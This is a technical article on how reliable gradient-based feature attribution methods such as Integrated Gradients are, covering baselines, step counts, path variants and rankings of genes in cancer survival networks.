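# Reliability of gradient-based feature attribution for neural network predictions

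## What a gradient-based feature ranking is and how it can be wrong

Gradient-based feature attribution methods are used to explain a trained neural network's predictions. For a single prediction, they give each input feature a number, called an attribution, for its part in the result, computed from the derivatives of the network's output. Sorting the features by attribution, usually after pooling over many samples, produces a feature ranking, and people read the top features as the ones that drive the prediction. Researchers apply these methods to images, text and molecules. Rankings matter especially in genomics, where one sample can contain thousands of measurements and a laboratory can follow up only a few.

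*Anchor-driven Multi-modal Multi-scale Expert Selection for Survival Prediction* (2026) is typical of how these rankings are currently used. Its model predicts survival in patients with glioma, a kind of brain tumor, and bar charts show the 25 genes with the largest attributions. For one high-risk patient, the gene SPP1 strongly raises the predicted risk. Earlier studies had linked SPP1 to glioma progression and poor survival, and the paper concludes from matches like this that the model captures meaningful biology. It may well do so, but the bar charts leave several questions open, and each needs different evidence.

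### From a network to a ranking

Once training ends, a network is a fixed function f that turns a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), into an output f(x). *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods* (Zuo, Yang and Zhao, 2026) provides the running example, in which networks predict how long cancer patients survive. Each input describes one patient's tumor by the expression levels of 2,000 genes (roughly, how active each gene is). The network has four layers of 256 units and outputs survival probabilities for successive stretches of time. Adding these up and flipping the sign gives a single risk score, where a higher score means a shorter predicted survival. Zuo and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 15 cancer types, with 287 to 918 patients per type, and took the 100 highest-ranked genes from each model.

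Because f is differentiable almost everywhere, it makes sense to ask how the output changes when one gene's expression moves slightly and the other 1,999 stay put. The answer is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ. All the partial derivatives together,

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂xₙ),

make up the input gradient, also known as saliency. Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains the network in the first place, yields all 2,000 of them in one backward pass, whereas nudging the genes one at a time would take 2,000 extra runs per patient. The sign of a derivative gives the direction of the effect and its size gives the strength. If the derivative for a gene is 0.4, raising its expression by 0.1 raises the predicted risk by about 0.04. It is only "about" because f is curved, and the derivative describes the immediate neighborhood of x.

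The gradient belongs to one patient. At another patient's x the derivatives will generally differ, so the explanation is local. A global attribution describes the model's behavior over a whole dataset, and a common recipe is to average the absolute local values,

Aᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ |aᵢ(x⁽ᵏ⁾)|,

where aᵢ(x⁽ᵏ⁾) is the attribution of feature i for sample k and N is the number of samples. Sorting by Aᵢ gives the ranking. Other recipes exist. *Identifying common transcriptome signatures of cancer by interpreting deep learning models* selects genes by their median attribution across tumors, while Hanczar, Zehraoui and colleagues (2020), in *Biological interpretation of deep neural network for phenotype prediction*, averaged the scores of all the test samples that their network classified as cancer.

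Combining the gradients from many examples into one ranking loses information. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explained a classifier that separates one iris species, versicolor, from two others, setosa and virginica. Setosa has smaller petals than versicolor, and virginica has larger ones. The gradients for petal size therefore point in opposite directions in the two groups, and a plain average over both would partly cancel the most informative measurement in the data. Averaging absolute values prevents the cancellation but loses the direction. Hanczar and colleagues found a related problem in a cancer network trained on 22,310 tissue samples. The units most responsible for the prediction could be very different for two samples to which the network gave the same label. A gene that ranks fifth overall may matter a great deal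 for some patients and hardly at all for the rest.

Baehrens and colleagues worked mostly with older kinds of classifier. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the idea to deep image-recognition networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. In a linear model, they reasoned, the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is approximately linear close to any given image, so the gradient can take the place of the weights. Ranking pixels by the size of the gradient gave maps good enough to help locate the object in the picture. However, such a ranking can miss important features because of saturation. When a gene's expression is so high that raising it further no longer changes the predicted risk, the derivative for that gene is near zero, even if the gene is the reason the risk is high. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) addressed this in *Axiomatic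 Attribution for Deep Networks* with Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along the path from a reference input, the baseline, to the actual one. Zuo and colleagues included it among the six methods they compared.

### Three claims in one list

Researchers use the top 100 genes for purposes that depend on different claims. Hanczar and colleagues give two reasons for interpreting such a network. Physicians need to know that its predictions are not based on an artifact of the data, and an accurate network may have found patterns that suggest new biological hypotheses. Zuo and colleagues look for biomarkers, genes whose expression helps to sort patients by risk or suggests a treatment target.

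One claim is that the same list of genes would come out again. This depends on stability, which is how little a ranking changes when the random seed, the data split, the input or the settings change. Another claim is that the model relies on these genes. This depends on faithfulness, which is how well the ranking matches what the model f does with its features. Faithfulness concerns only f, so in the running case even a perfectly faithful ranking would describe a modest predictor. The networks reached a median C-index of only 0.622 (the share of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5).

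The strongest claim is that the genes matter in the disease itself, not just in the model. *Toward trustworthy virtual cells* says that, to support this claim, perturbing the proposed driver in an experiment should have an effect in the predicted direction. Agreement with the literature, as with SPP1, falls well short of that standard. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* follows Jacovi and Goldberg in calling an explanation plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is faithful to the model.

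A feature ranking can stay the same across reruns and still misrepresent the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. They then explained the model with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among features by averaging what each one adds over every order in which the features could join. The observational version, which fills in missing features from their correlations with the known ones, gave credit to body mass index even though the model had never received it. In a survey of that size, the correlations should barely change between reruns, so the same error would recur. Gradient methods can also repeat an error. Some ignore information in the top layers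 of the network, as *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* notes, and rerunning them does not reveal the omission.

A faithful ranking can also be misleading about the world. Suppose a model's only inputs are 150 genes drawn at random from the genome. A faithful ranking of its features can include only those genes, yet the model would probably still predict breast cancer survival. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) found a significant association with survival for more than 90% of random sets of over 100 genes. They also found one for a set of genes that earlier work had linked to laughing after a meal. These associations arise largely because many genes track cell proliferation. In their main group of patients, 58% of the genes on the array correlated with an index of proliferation,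 and adjusting for that index removed almost all of the association. A ranking could therefore show correctly that a network relies heavily on a gene linked to laughter, but the researcher would have learned mainly that fast-growing tumors are dangerous.

True findings, for their part, can fail to come out again. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, went back to a single dataset of 96 patients and 5,852 genes, of which 1,234 correlated with the outcome at an expected false discovery rate of 10%. They repeatedly drew 77 of the 96 patients and listed the 70 most strongly correlated genes. Any two draws had at least 58 patients in common, yet two lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. Under a resampling scheme that better imitates independent groups of patients, the overlap fell to 12.2. There was no neural network here to blame, only plain correlation,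 and most of the genes on either list presumably did have a real association with survival. (An association is a weak kind of truth, admittedly. It falls short of the perturbation test.)

A ranking that is more faithful to the model can also be less accurate about the process behind the data. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression data from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 out of 1,000 genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. Observational Shapley values, which spread credit across correlated genes, recovered more of the 40 causal genes than interventional Shapley values, which credit only the genes the model uses. On a model of loan defaults, the interventional ranking did better. Resetting applicants' features to the average in that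 order lowered their predicted risk of default much faster than following the observational ranking. Chen and colleagues conclude that the right method depends on whether one wants to explain the model or the process behind the data. This advice is sensible but hard to apply to a survival network, because its users usually want one ranking to explain both.

### Why thousands of genes make it harder

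All three claims are harder to support with 2,000 features than with ten. Take a linear model with 2,000 weights and 500 patients. The weights that reproduce any given set of predictions on those patients fill a space of at least 1,500 dimensions, so infinitely many models make the same predictions for these patients while weighting the genes differently. A neural network has even more freedom, since the first layer in the running case alone has 512,000 weights. Penalties on large weights and early stopping narrow the choice, but chance can still affect which weights training produces. In experiments, *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) found that adding many noise features could distort the ranking of strongly predictive features. The paper speculates that more noise features give the network more chances to exploit one of them by mistake.

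Accurate predictions do not guarantee a stable feature ranking. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled 1,372 breast cancer samples from eight datasets and built gene signatures from parts of the pool. With 300 samples, different signatures agreed on up to 94.61% of predicted outcomes, but even with 600, the signatures themselves overlapped by only 16.56% on average. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated that a typical overlap of one half would require several thousand breast cancer patients, while the largest group in the running case has 918.

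Correlation between genes can also make a ranking misleading or unstable. Genes work in pathways, and their expression tends to rise and fall together. *Assessment and Optimization of Explainable Machine Learning Models Applied to Transcriptomic Data* points out that a model may use only one of two highly correlated genes. It may also use both, which dilutes the credit each receives. If it uses one, a ranking can be faithful to the model and still change when the model is retrained and happens to use the other gene. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), two tumor measurements with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48% across 50 tree-based models of breast cancer data, close to the 50% expected if their order were random.

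A ranking can also be unreliable because many features have similar scores. In the 2005 study by Ein-Dor and colleagues, the leading genes had correlations with survival of 0.3 to 0.5, and the sampling noise with 77 patients was about 0.1, so the difference between rank 70 and rank 71 means very little. Seven other groups of 70 genes, including one from ranks 701 to 770, predicted outcome as well as the top 70 did.

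Newer work on neural networks is more mixed. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports gene rankings that are fairly reproducible across training seeds. For most groups of genes, the median standard deviation of a gene's percentile rank under Integrated Gradients was around 0.1, compared with 0.278 for unrelated rankings. On a list of 2,000 genes, 0.1 is about 200 places, which could easily move a gene into or out of the top 100, although the genes at the very top may well move less. Changing the data is a harsher test than changing the seed, and *RoSHAP* (2026) shows that the three top-ranked genes for a cancer classifier vary from one train–test split to another. Stability also depends on the choice of model. In *Benchmarking computational methods for multi-omics biomarker discovery in cancer*, the most and least stable methods tested were both deep-learning methods.

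Even a new split reuses the same pool of patients. Pilodiya, Noori Hoshyar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery*, reviewed 70 studies and found that 62 used the breast cancer patients from one public collection, The Cancer Genome Atlas, which is also the source of the running case. Of the 59 studies that trained a model to predict known labels, only one tested its complete model on an independent group of patients. Evidence that a result would come out again has therefore mostly been limited to the patients in this collection.

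Feature rankings are hard to check because there is no correct ranking to compare them with. For the 2,000 genes, there is no list of what the network uses and no complete list of what drives the cancer. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate errors in the model, errors in the attribution method, and artifacts of altering the data. If a researcher scrambles the top-ranked features and the output drops, the features may have mattered, or the output may have dropped because the network was never trained on such an input. Planting a known signal in the data does not fully solve this problem, because a trained network can get the labels right while ignoring some of the planted features. *AttributionLab* (2023) therefore designs both the data and the network by hand, so that the features in use are known for certain. However, a method's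 performance on hand-built networks may be a biased guide to its performance on trained ones.

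## Computing Integrated Gradients and choosing its baseline and path

Integrated Gradients scores a feature by averaging its partial derivative along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. It then multiplies that average by the distance the feature covers on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the survival networks of Zuo and colleagues, x is one patient's 2,000 expression values, x′ is a reference profile, and the result is one number per gene. The method leaves the trained network unchanged, but the user has to choose an output, a baseline and a number of steps, and each choice can change the ranking of genes.

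### The calculation step by step

The function f must return a single number, so the user first decides which number to explain. In the survival networks, this is the risk score. For a classifier, it can be either a logit, the raw score for one class, or the probability that the softmax function computes from all the logits. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, uses the probability that a photograph shows a fireboat.

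With two classes, the probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the logit, and the chain rule gives

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) ∂z/∂xᵢ.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Explaining the probability therefore gives most of the weight to the part of the path where the prediction is near 50%, while explaining the logit weights the whole path equally. If z is a linear function of the features, both choices produce the same ranking because the factor scales every feature's gradient equally, but in a deep network the rankings can differ. With more than two classes, a feature can also raise the probability of "fireboat" just by lowering another class's logit, which an explanation of the fireboat logit would not show.

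After choosing a baseline x′, the user builds m inputs along the straight line from x′ to x, given by x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m. If the baseline is all zeros and m is 50, the tenth input has every gene at 20% of the patient's value. Backpropagation gives the gradient at each input, and the average of the m gradients approximates the integral. Multiplying a gene's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ converts it from risk per unit of expression into an amount of risk, which is the gene's attribution. Finally, the user adds up the attributions and compares the total with f(x) − f(x′).

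Integrated Gradients takes one backward pass per step, regardless of the number of genes. With 200 steps, computing attributions for the 918 patients in the largest survival group takes 183,600 gradient evaluations, which is little computation for a network of that size.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the benefit of averaging with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(u) equals u for positive u and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so saliency assigns x an attribution of 0, even though the output depends only on x. On the path from a baseline of 0 to the input of 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals f(2) − f(0).

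Deep networks saturate in much the same way. In the TensorFlow example, which starts from a black image, the probability of "fireboat" levels off at about 40% once the image reaches about 60% of its full brightness. Beyond that point the average gradient is close to zero, so most of the gradient that Integrated Gradients accumulates comes from the darker versions of the image.

### What the axioms do and do not guarantee

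Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method by the axioms it satisfies.

*Sensitivity* requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the network gives them different outputs, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. Saliency fails this requirement in the example above. A companion axiom, sensitivity(b), requires an attribution of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on. Both axioms help guard against gross errors, but they cover few real cases. A real patient differs from the baseline in nearly all 2,000 genes, so sensitivity does not constrain the score of any particular gene. Sensitivity(b) seldom applies because training rarely sets a gene's influence to exactly zero.

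*Implementation invariance* requires identical attributions for two networks that compute the same function, even if their layers are arranged differently. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two older methods that pass credit backward layer by layer, violate it because they replace gradients with finite differences, for which the chain rule generally fails. The axiom does not guarantee stable attributions under retraining, because two training runs almost never produce the same function. Even if the two networks give the same output for every patient in the dataset, they can differ along the path from the baseline, which runs through expression profiles that no patient has.

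*Completeness* requires the attributions to add up to f(x) − f(x′). Integrated Gradients satisfies it because summing (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ over all features gives the rate at which f changes along the path, and integrating that rate gives the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues prove this for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, which includes networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling. Completeness implies sensitivity, because when only one feature differs, the whole change has to go to it. However, completeness fixes only the total, so attributions can satisfy it and still divide the credit badly among features.

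The axioms also allow several methods. Any smooth path from baseline to input defines an attribution method, called a path method, that satisfies completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues, citing a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, state that path methods are the only ones that always satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, sensitivity(b) and linearity. (Linearity means that if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.) Among single paths, only the straight line always gives equal credit to two features that play identical roles and have equal values.

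Methods that average over several paths can also pass these tests, and their attributions can differ from those of Integrated Gradients. Take f = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients assigns the entire output to x₁ because x₁ is smaller than x₂ all along the line. The Shapley–Shubik method, which moves one feature at a time and averages over both orders, gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

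### How the baseline changes the ranking

No axiom determines the baseline. Its effect is already visible in the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (3, 1), where the output is 3. The derivative with respect to each feature is simply the value of the other. From the baseline (0, 0), x₁ travels a distance of 3 while x₂ averages 0.5, so x₁ receives 1.5. Two other baselines give different answers:

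| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0 | 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 |

For the same function and input, x₂ ranks first from the baseline (1, 0) and x₁ ranks first from (0, 0.5). The completeness check cannot determine which baseline to use, because the attributions in every row sum to 3. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, but all three baselines meet that condition. They add that a baseline should convey a complete absence of signal, because otherwise the attributions may reflect peculiarities of the baseline instead of the input.

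How to represent an absent feature depends on the data. *FRInGe* (2026), which reviews earlier work on the problem, describes baselines as encoding different notions of "missingness". With any baseline, a feature whose value equals its baseline value receives an attribution of exactly zero. In the example, a baseline of (3, 0) would assign all of the attribution to x₂ and none to x₁.

The usual baseline for images is black, so the attributions explain why the network responds more strongly to the image than to a black one. A black pixel gets zero attribution, even if it belongs to a dark object that the network relies on. An image of random noise also lacks objects, but Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that a black baseline may show edges more cleanly. For recordings of the brain's electrical activity, *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026)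 compares a baseline of zeros, which represents no signal, with Gaussian noise that has the mean and variance of the training data. With the noise baseline, a feature's attribution should depend more on its pattern in time than on the mere presence of a signal.

In gene expression data, the meaning of a zero baseline depends on preprocessing. On a raw or logarithmic scale, zero typically means that a gene is silent, so the all-zero baseline represents a tumor with no active genes, which no living tumor resembles. The genes that differ most from this baseline are the highly expressed ones, including those that are active in every tissue and have no special link to cancer. Many pipelines, however, first standardize each gene by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that zero represents the average patient. If a paper reports a "zero baseline" without describing its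 preprocessing, readers can't tell which of these it used.

A mean baseline explains why a patient's predicted risk differs from the prediction for someone with average expression of every gene. This is usually the more relevant comparison for a biomarker search. However, the model's output for the average profile is not near zero, and the attributions account only for the difference from that output. Using the mean of healthy tissue samples would shift the comparison toward what distinguishes the tumor from normal tissue. That could favor genes that are altered in every patient and therefore do little to predict who survives longer.

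Genotype data usually record how many copies of one version of a variant a person carries: 0, 1 or 2. The all-zero baseline is then a person with no copies of the counted version at any variant. Which version the file counts is a convention, so recoding a variant changes the baseline. Using the most common genotype at each variant avoids this problem and shows which of a person's less common genotypes affect the prediction. The most common genotype is not always zero copies of the rarer version. If that version has a frequency of 40%, random mating gives 48% of people one copy and 36% none. A mean baseline would use 0.8 copies at this variant, which nobody has. The drawback of using the most common genotype is that everyone who has it scores zero at that variant, even if it is the harmful one.

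Users can also take real samples as baselines. The attributions then explain the difference between two samples, such as two patients, and they vary with the baseline sample, so users normally average over many baselines. *FRInGe* cites work in particle physics in which averaging over ordinary background events gave more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline.

For the survival networks, the mean of the training patients seems a sensible default baseline, because the purpose is to tell patients apart. Repeating the calculation with a second defensible baseline would show how many of the top 100 genes rank there only because of the baseline chosen.

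### How many steps are enough

A computer approximates the integral with a sum, which is inaccurate if it has too few steps. In the saturation example, where the true attribution is 1, five steps give 0.8, 51 steps give 0.98 and 501 steps give 0.998. The error comes from the step that straddles the corner at x = 1, where the gradient jumps.

*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound for the general case. If g(α) is the quantity to be integrated, the error is at most about

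½ Σₖ |g′(αₖ)| (αₖ₊₁ − αₖ)².

Doubling the number of equal steps doubles the number of terms but cuts each to a quarter, so the bound halves. By this bound, steps are most useful where the gradient changes quickly, so the paper places more of them there. TensorFlow's tutorial instead uses the trapezoid rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step. This is exact when the gradient changes linearly, as in the x₁x₂ example.

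Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They advise comparing the total attribution with f(x) − f(x′) and adding steps if they don't roughly match. On a real dataset with 6,941 features, *Causal Integrated Gradients* reports a median gap of 0.0033 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. The largest gap was about 200,000 times the smallest, which is a good reason to check every sample, not just the average.

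A small completeness gap does not guarantee that each feature's attribution is accurate. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error of the integral summed over all features. Errors in single features can therefore cancel. For example, take f = x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), where the correct attributions are 1 and −1. Approximating the integral with a single step at the end of the path gives 2 and −2. Both values are double the correct ones, but they still sum to 0, which is the change in f, so the completeness check shows no error.

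A safer test is to increase the number of steps and check whether the individual attributions and their order still change. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) did this for the contributions of pathways in an image network, using 512 steps as the reference. Even with 8 steps, the fewest tested, the completeness error was below 1% of the output difference. By 64 steps, the overlap between the lists of top pathways and the reference lists exceeded 0.9 for the vast majority of images. A ranking of 2,000 genes with many near-ties may well need more steps, since a numerical error of 5% could exceed the difference between neighboring genes.

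The number of steps can vary by input. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains language models, used 512 steps for 123 of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the remaining five. This took 28% of the gradient evaluations needed to use 2,048 steps for all of them. The paper did not run that fuller version, so the loss in accuracy from using fewer steps is unknown.

### Noise along the path

Integrated Gradients scores can contain noise even when the integral is computed exactly. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) followed the gradients of an image network along the line from a black image to a photograph. Over the last 70% of the path, the output hardly changed, yet the gradients remained large. This is possible because the terms (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ have opposite signs and cancel in the sum over pixels. The terms for a single pixel do not necessarily cancel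 as α increases, since gradients at different points on the path tend to be similar. Pixels unrelated to the prediction then build up positive or negative scores. The attributions can still satisfy completeness because these scores offset one another.

Part of the problem is probably that the intermediate inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Halfway between an all-zero baseline and a tumor's expression profile, every gene is at half its level in the tumor, including genes that every cell expresses. Similarly, no real genotype has half a copy of an allele. The network was not trained to produce sensible outputs at such points, but Integrated Gradients gives their gradients the same weight as those near the patient's actual input.

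The baseline affects how far the path strays from real data. If the patients form one roughly oval cloud, a line from the mean to any patient stays inside it. If they fall into distinct tumor subtypes, the mean may lie in an empty region between them. A line between two patients of the same subtype is likely to stay closer to real data than a line from zero, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Other paths and other ways to divide the credit

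Guided Integrated Gradients, the remedy that Kapishnikov and colleagues propose, keeps the same start and end points but uses a path that depends on the model f. At each step, it moves only the 10% of features with the smallest absolute gradients among those that have not yet reached their final values. Features with large gradients therefore move after most of the others are in place. The attributions remain complete, but each step depends on the result of the previous one, so the steps cannot run in parallel.

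In the x₁x₂ example, avoiding large gradients makes the ranking depend even more heavily on the baseline. Suppose Guided Integrated Gradients moves one feature at a time. At the baseline (1, 0), the gradient is 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so x₁ moves first. It goes from 1 to 3 while x₂ is still 0, so the output doesn't change until x₂ moves. The method therefore attributes 0 to x₁ and 3 to x₂, whereas the straight line gives 1 and 2. From the baseline (0, 0.5), it attributes 3 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

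The guided path had mixed results in image tests. Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well attributions matched regions that people had marked, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On ImageNet photographs, attributions for one network scored 0.655 with the straight line and 0.712 with the guided path. On 165 retina images from a diabetes test, the straight line scored 0.833 and the guided path 0.619, possibly because an unconstrained path strays too far from realistic retinas. Forcing the guided path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised its score to 0.863. These scores call for some caution because matching marked regions partly depends on finding outlines. On another photograph collection, an edge detector that doesn't use the network scored 0.606, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.557.

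Blur Integrated Gradients, from *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), uses a path from a heavily blurred version of the image to the sharp one, so the intermediate images are out of focus instead of dark. The user no longer picks a separate baseline but has to choose a maximum blur strong enough to remove the information. The method also works on one-dimensional signals, but it has no obvious meaning for gene expression, because blurring mixes neighbors and a list of genes has no natural order. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes another family of methods, which use a generative model to keep the path close to realistic data. Their explanations therefore depend on how good the generative model is.

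Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, keep the path and change how each step divides the credit. Between two neighboring points the output changes by some amount d. Integrated Gradients credits feature i with its gradient gᵢ times its own movement. IDGI credits it with

d · gᵢ² / Σⱼ gⱼ².

IDGI is based on the argument that only movement in the direction of the gradient changes the output, so the rest of the step contributes only noise. It improved Integrated Gradients on all 11 image classifiers tested. On DenseNet121, for example, it raised the insertion score from 0.293 to 0.441. This score measures how quickly the predicted probability recovers as an image's pixels are restored in order of attribution. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, repeated the tests on ten networks and mostly obtained the same improvements. They also found IDGI more sensitive to the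 number of steps than the methods it modifies. This sensitivity is a problem because the shares in each step always add up to d, so the total is correct even with a handful of steps, and the completeness check cannot reveal that there are too few.

IDGI's formula uses squared gradients and omits the distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a gene with the same value in the patient and the baseline can still receive credit. IDGI's attributions also depend on the units of each feature. Measuring a feature in units ten times as large multiplies its gradient by ten and divides its distance from the baseline by ten, so its attribution under Integrated Gradients stays the same. Under IDGI, the feature's squared gradient grows a hundredfold and its share of the credit rises. Pixels all have the same scale, but for a model that combines gene expression with age and tumor size, IDGI would rank the features differently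 depending on how someone scaled the inputs.

### The entropy-regularized method and the 2026 comparison

In November 2026, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, introduced a method that divides the credit in each step more evenly. ERIG, as they call it, replaces IDGI's shares with

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ).

These are the most even shares possible (those with maximum entropy) that still give a required amount of weight to features with large gradients. A small temperature τ concentrates the credit on a few features, and a very large one gives every feature the same share. Myana and colleagues prove that the part of an attribution's instability that comes from changing shares has an upper bound proportional to 1/τ. Stability alone is a poor guide to choosing τ, because equal shares would be perfectly stable but uninformative.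 Myana and colleagues chose τ = 3 by experiment.

Let f = 3x₁ + x₂ be a linear function that ignores a third feature, with input (1, 1, 1) and baseline (0, 0, 0). Integrated Gradients returns the expected contributions of 3, 1 and 0. With the new shares, IDGI gives 3.6, 0.4 and 0, and ERIG with τ = 3 gives about 3.57, 0.25 and 0.18. ERIG gives the ignored feature credit because exp(0) is 1, which violates sensitivity(b). Both methods keep the features in the same order here, but their values no longer measure contributions. In a network with 2,000 genes as inputs, many small undeserved shares could add up to a large part of the total.

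Myana and colleagues compared ERIG with four path-based methods and with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The main comparison covered six image networks, with 200 steps and a black baseline for the path-based methods. Their results for one of these networks, ResNet101, illustrate the differences:

| Method | Deletion score (lower is better) | Overlap with object (higher is better) | Largest absolute change (lower is better) | Largest relative change (lower is better) | Milliseconds per step |
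|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.388 | 0.078 | 0.687 | 30.3 | 1.6 |
| Guided IG | 0.577 | 0.045 | 0.372 | 88.4 | 31.7 |
| Blur IG | 0.430 | 0.064 | 0.175 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| IDGI | 0.321 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 18.7 | 1.9 |
| ERIG | 0.327 | 0.162 | 0.00009 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.514 | 0.129 | 0.139 | 102.3 | not timed |

The deletion score is the most relevant measure for a feature ranking because it depends only on the order of the attributions. The test removes pixels in that order and tracks how fast the network's confidence falls. ERIG and IDGI nearly tied, and both beat ordinary Integrated Gradients, which uses a straight-line path, on all six networks. Guided Integrated Gradients did worse than ordinary Integrated Gradients on all six, despite its good results in 2021. Across all three measures of this kind, ERIG's average lead over the strongest competitor was 0.44%.

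Deletion scores depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, Integrated Gradients is among the methods with the best possible deletion score when zeros replace the deleted pixels. When random noise replaces them, different methods are optimal. A method may therefore score slightly higher in a deletion test more because it suits the test than because it explains the network better.

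ERIG led on overlap with the object by about 28% on average. IDGI had the lowest overlap on all six networks but was one of the best at deletion. Restoring the sign of each gradient in ERIG increased its overlap on every network but worsened its deletion score on ResNet101 from 0.327 to 0.700. A network can rely on the background, in which case a map that outlines the object would be misleading.

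The largest gains were in stability under small random changes to the image, where Myana and colleagues report an average improvement of about 55 times over the next-best method. Much of that improvement depends on how change is measured. ERIG's attributions changed 31 to 200 times less than the next-best method's in absolute terms, depending on the network, but the improvement was 1.4 to 13 times relative to the size of the attributions. Spreading a fixed total evenly over many pixels makes each attribution smaller, which also shrinks the absolute changes. The relative gain is still substantial, but some of it presumably comes from giving equal shares even to ignored features.

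Myana and colleagues also tried ERIG with twelve baselines on two of the networks. Plain colors mostly gave results close to those for black, although a randomly chosen color made the attributions on ResNet101 about a hundred times less stable. With Gaussian noise as the baseline, the overlap with the object fell by three quarters on EVA-02 but hardly changed on ResNet101. Testing a baseline on one network therefore can't replace testing it on the network to be explained.

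## Reducing gradient noise and pooling scores into a ranking

A trained network's gradient can differ sharply between two inputs that look identical. Integrated Gradients removes some of this variation by averaging gradients along a path, while SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the input. Ranking features also requires averaging scores over samples, and the averaging rule can determine which gene ranks first.

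### Why gradients change between nearby inputs

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each unit is either on or off for a given input, and the gradient stays constant until a unit switches. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) describes the input space as divided into exponentially many regions, with each gradient valid only in the small region around the input x. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use a single unit, ReLU(x − 10), to show how the gradient jumps when a unit switches. The gradient is 0 just below x = 10 and 1 just above, although the output barely changes.

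*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) showed that depth makes gradient noise worse. A route from the input to the output contributes to the gradient only if every unit along it is on. In a randomly initialized network, a typical input turns on half the units in each layer, but only a quarter are on for both of two typical inputs. The correlation between their gradients is 1/2ᴸ after L layers of ReLUs, or 1/16 after four. With skip connections, which let signals bypass layers, and suitable rescaling, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect, so these figures do not measure how noisy a trained network's gradients are.

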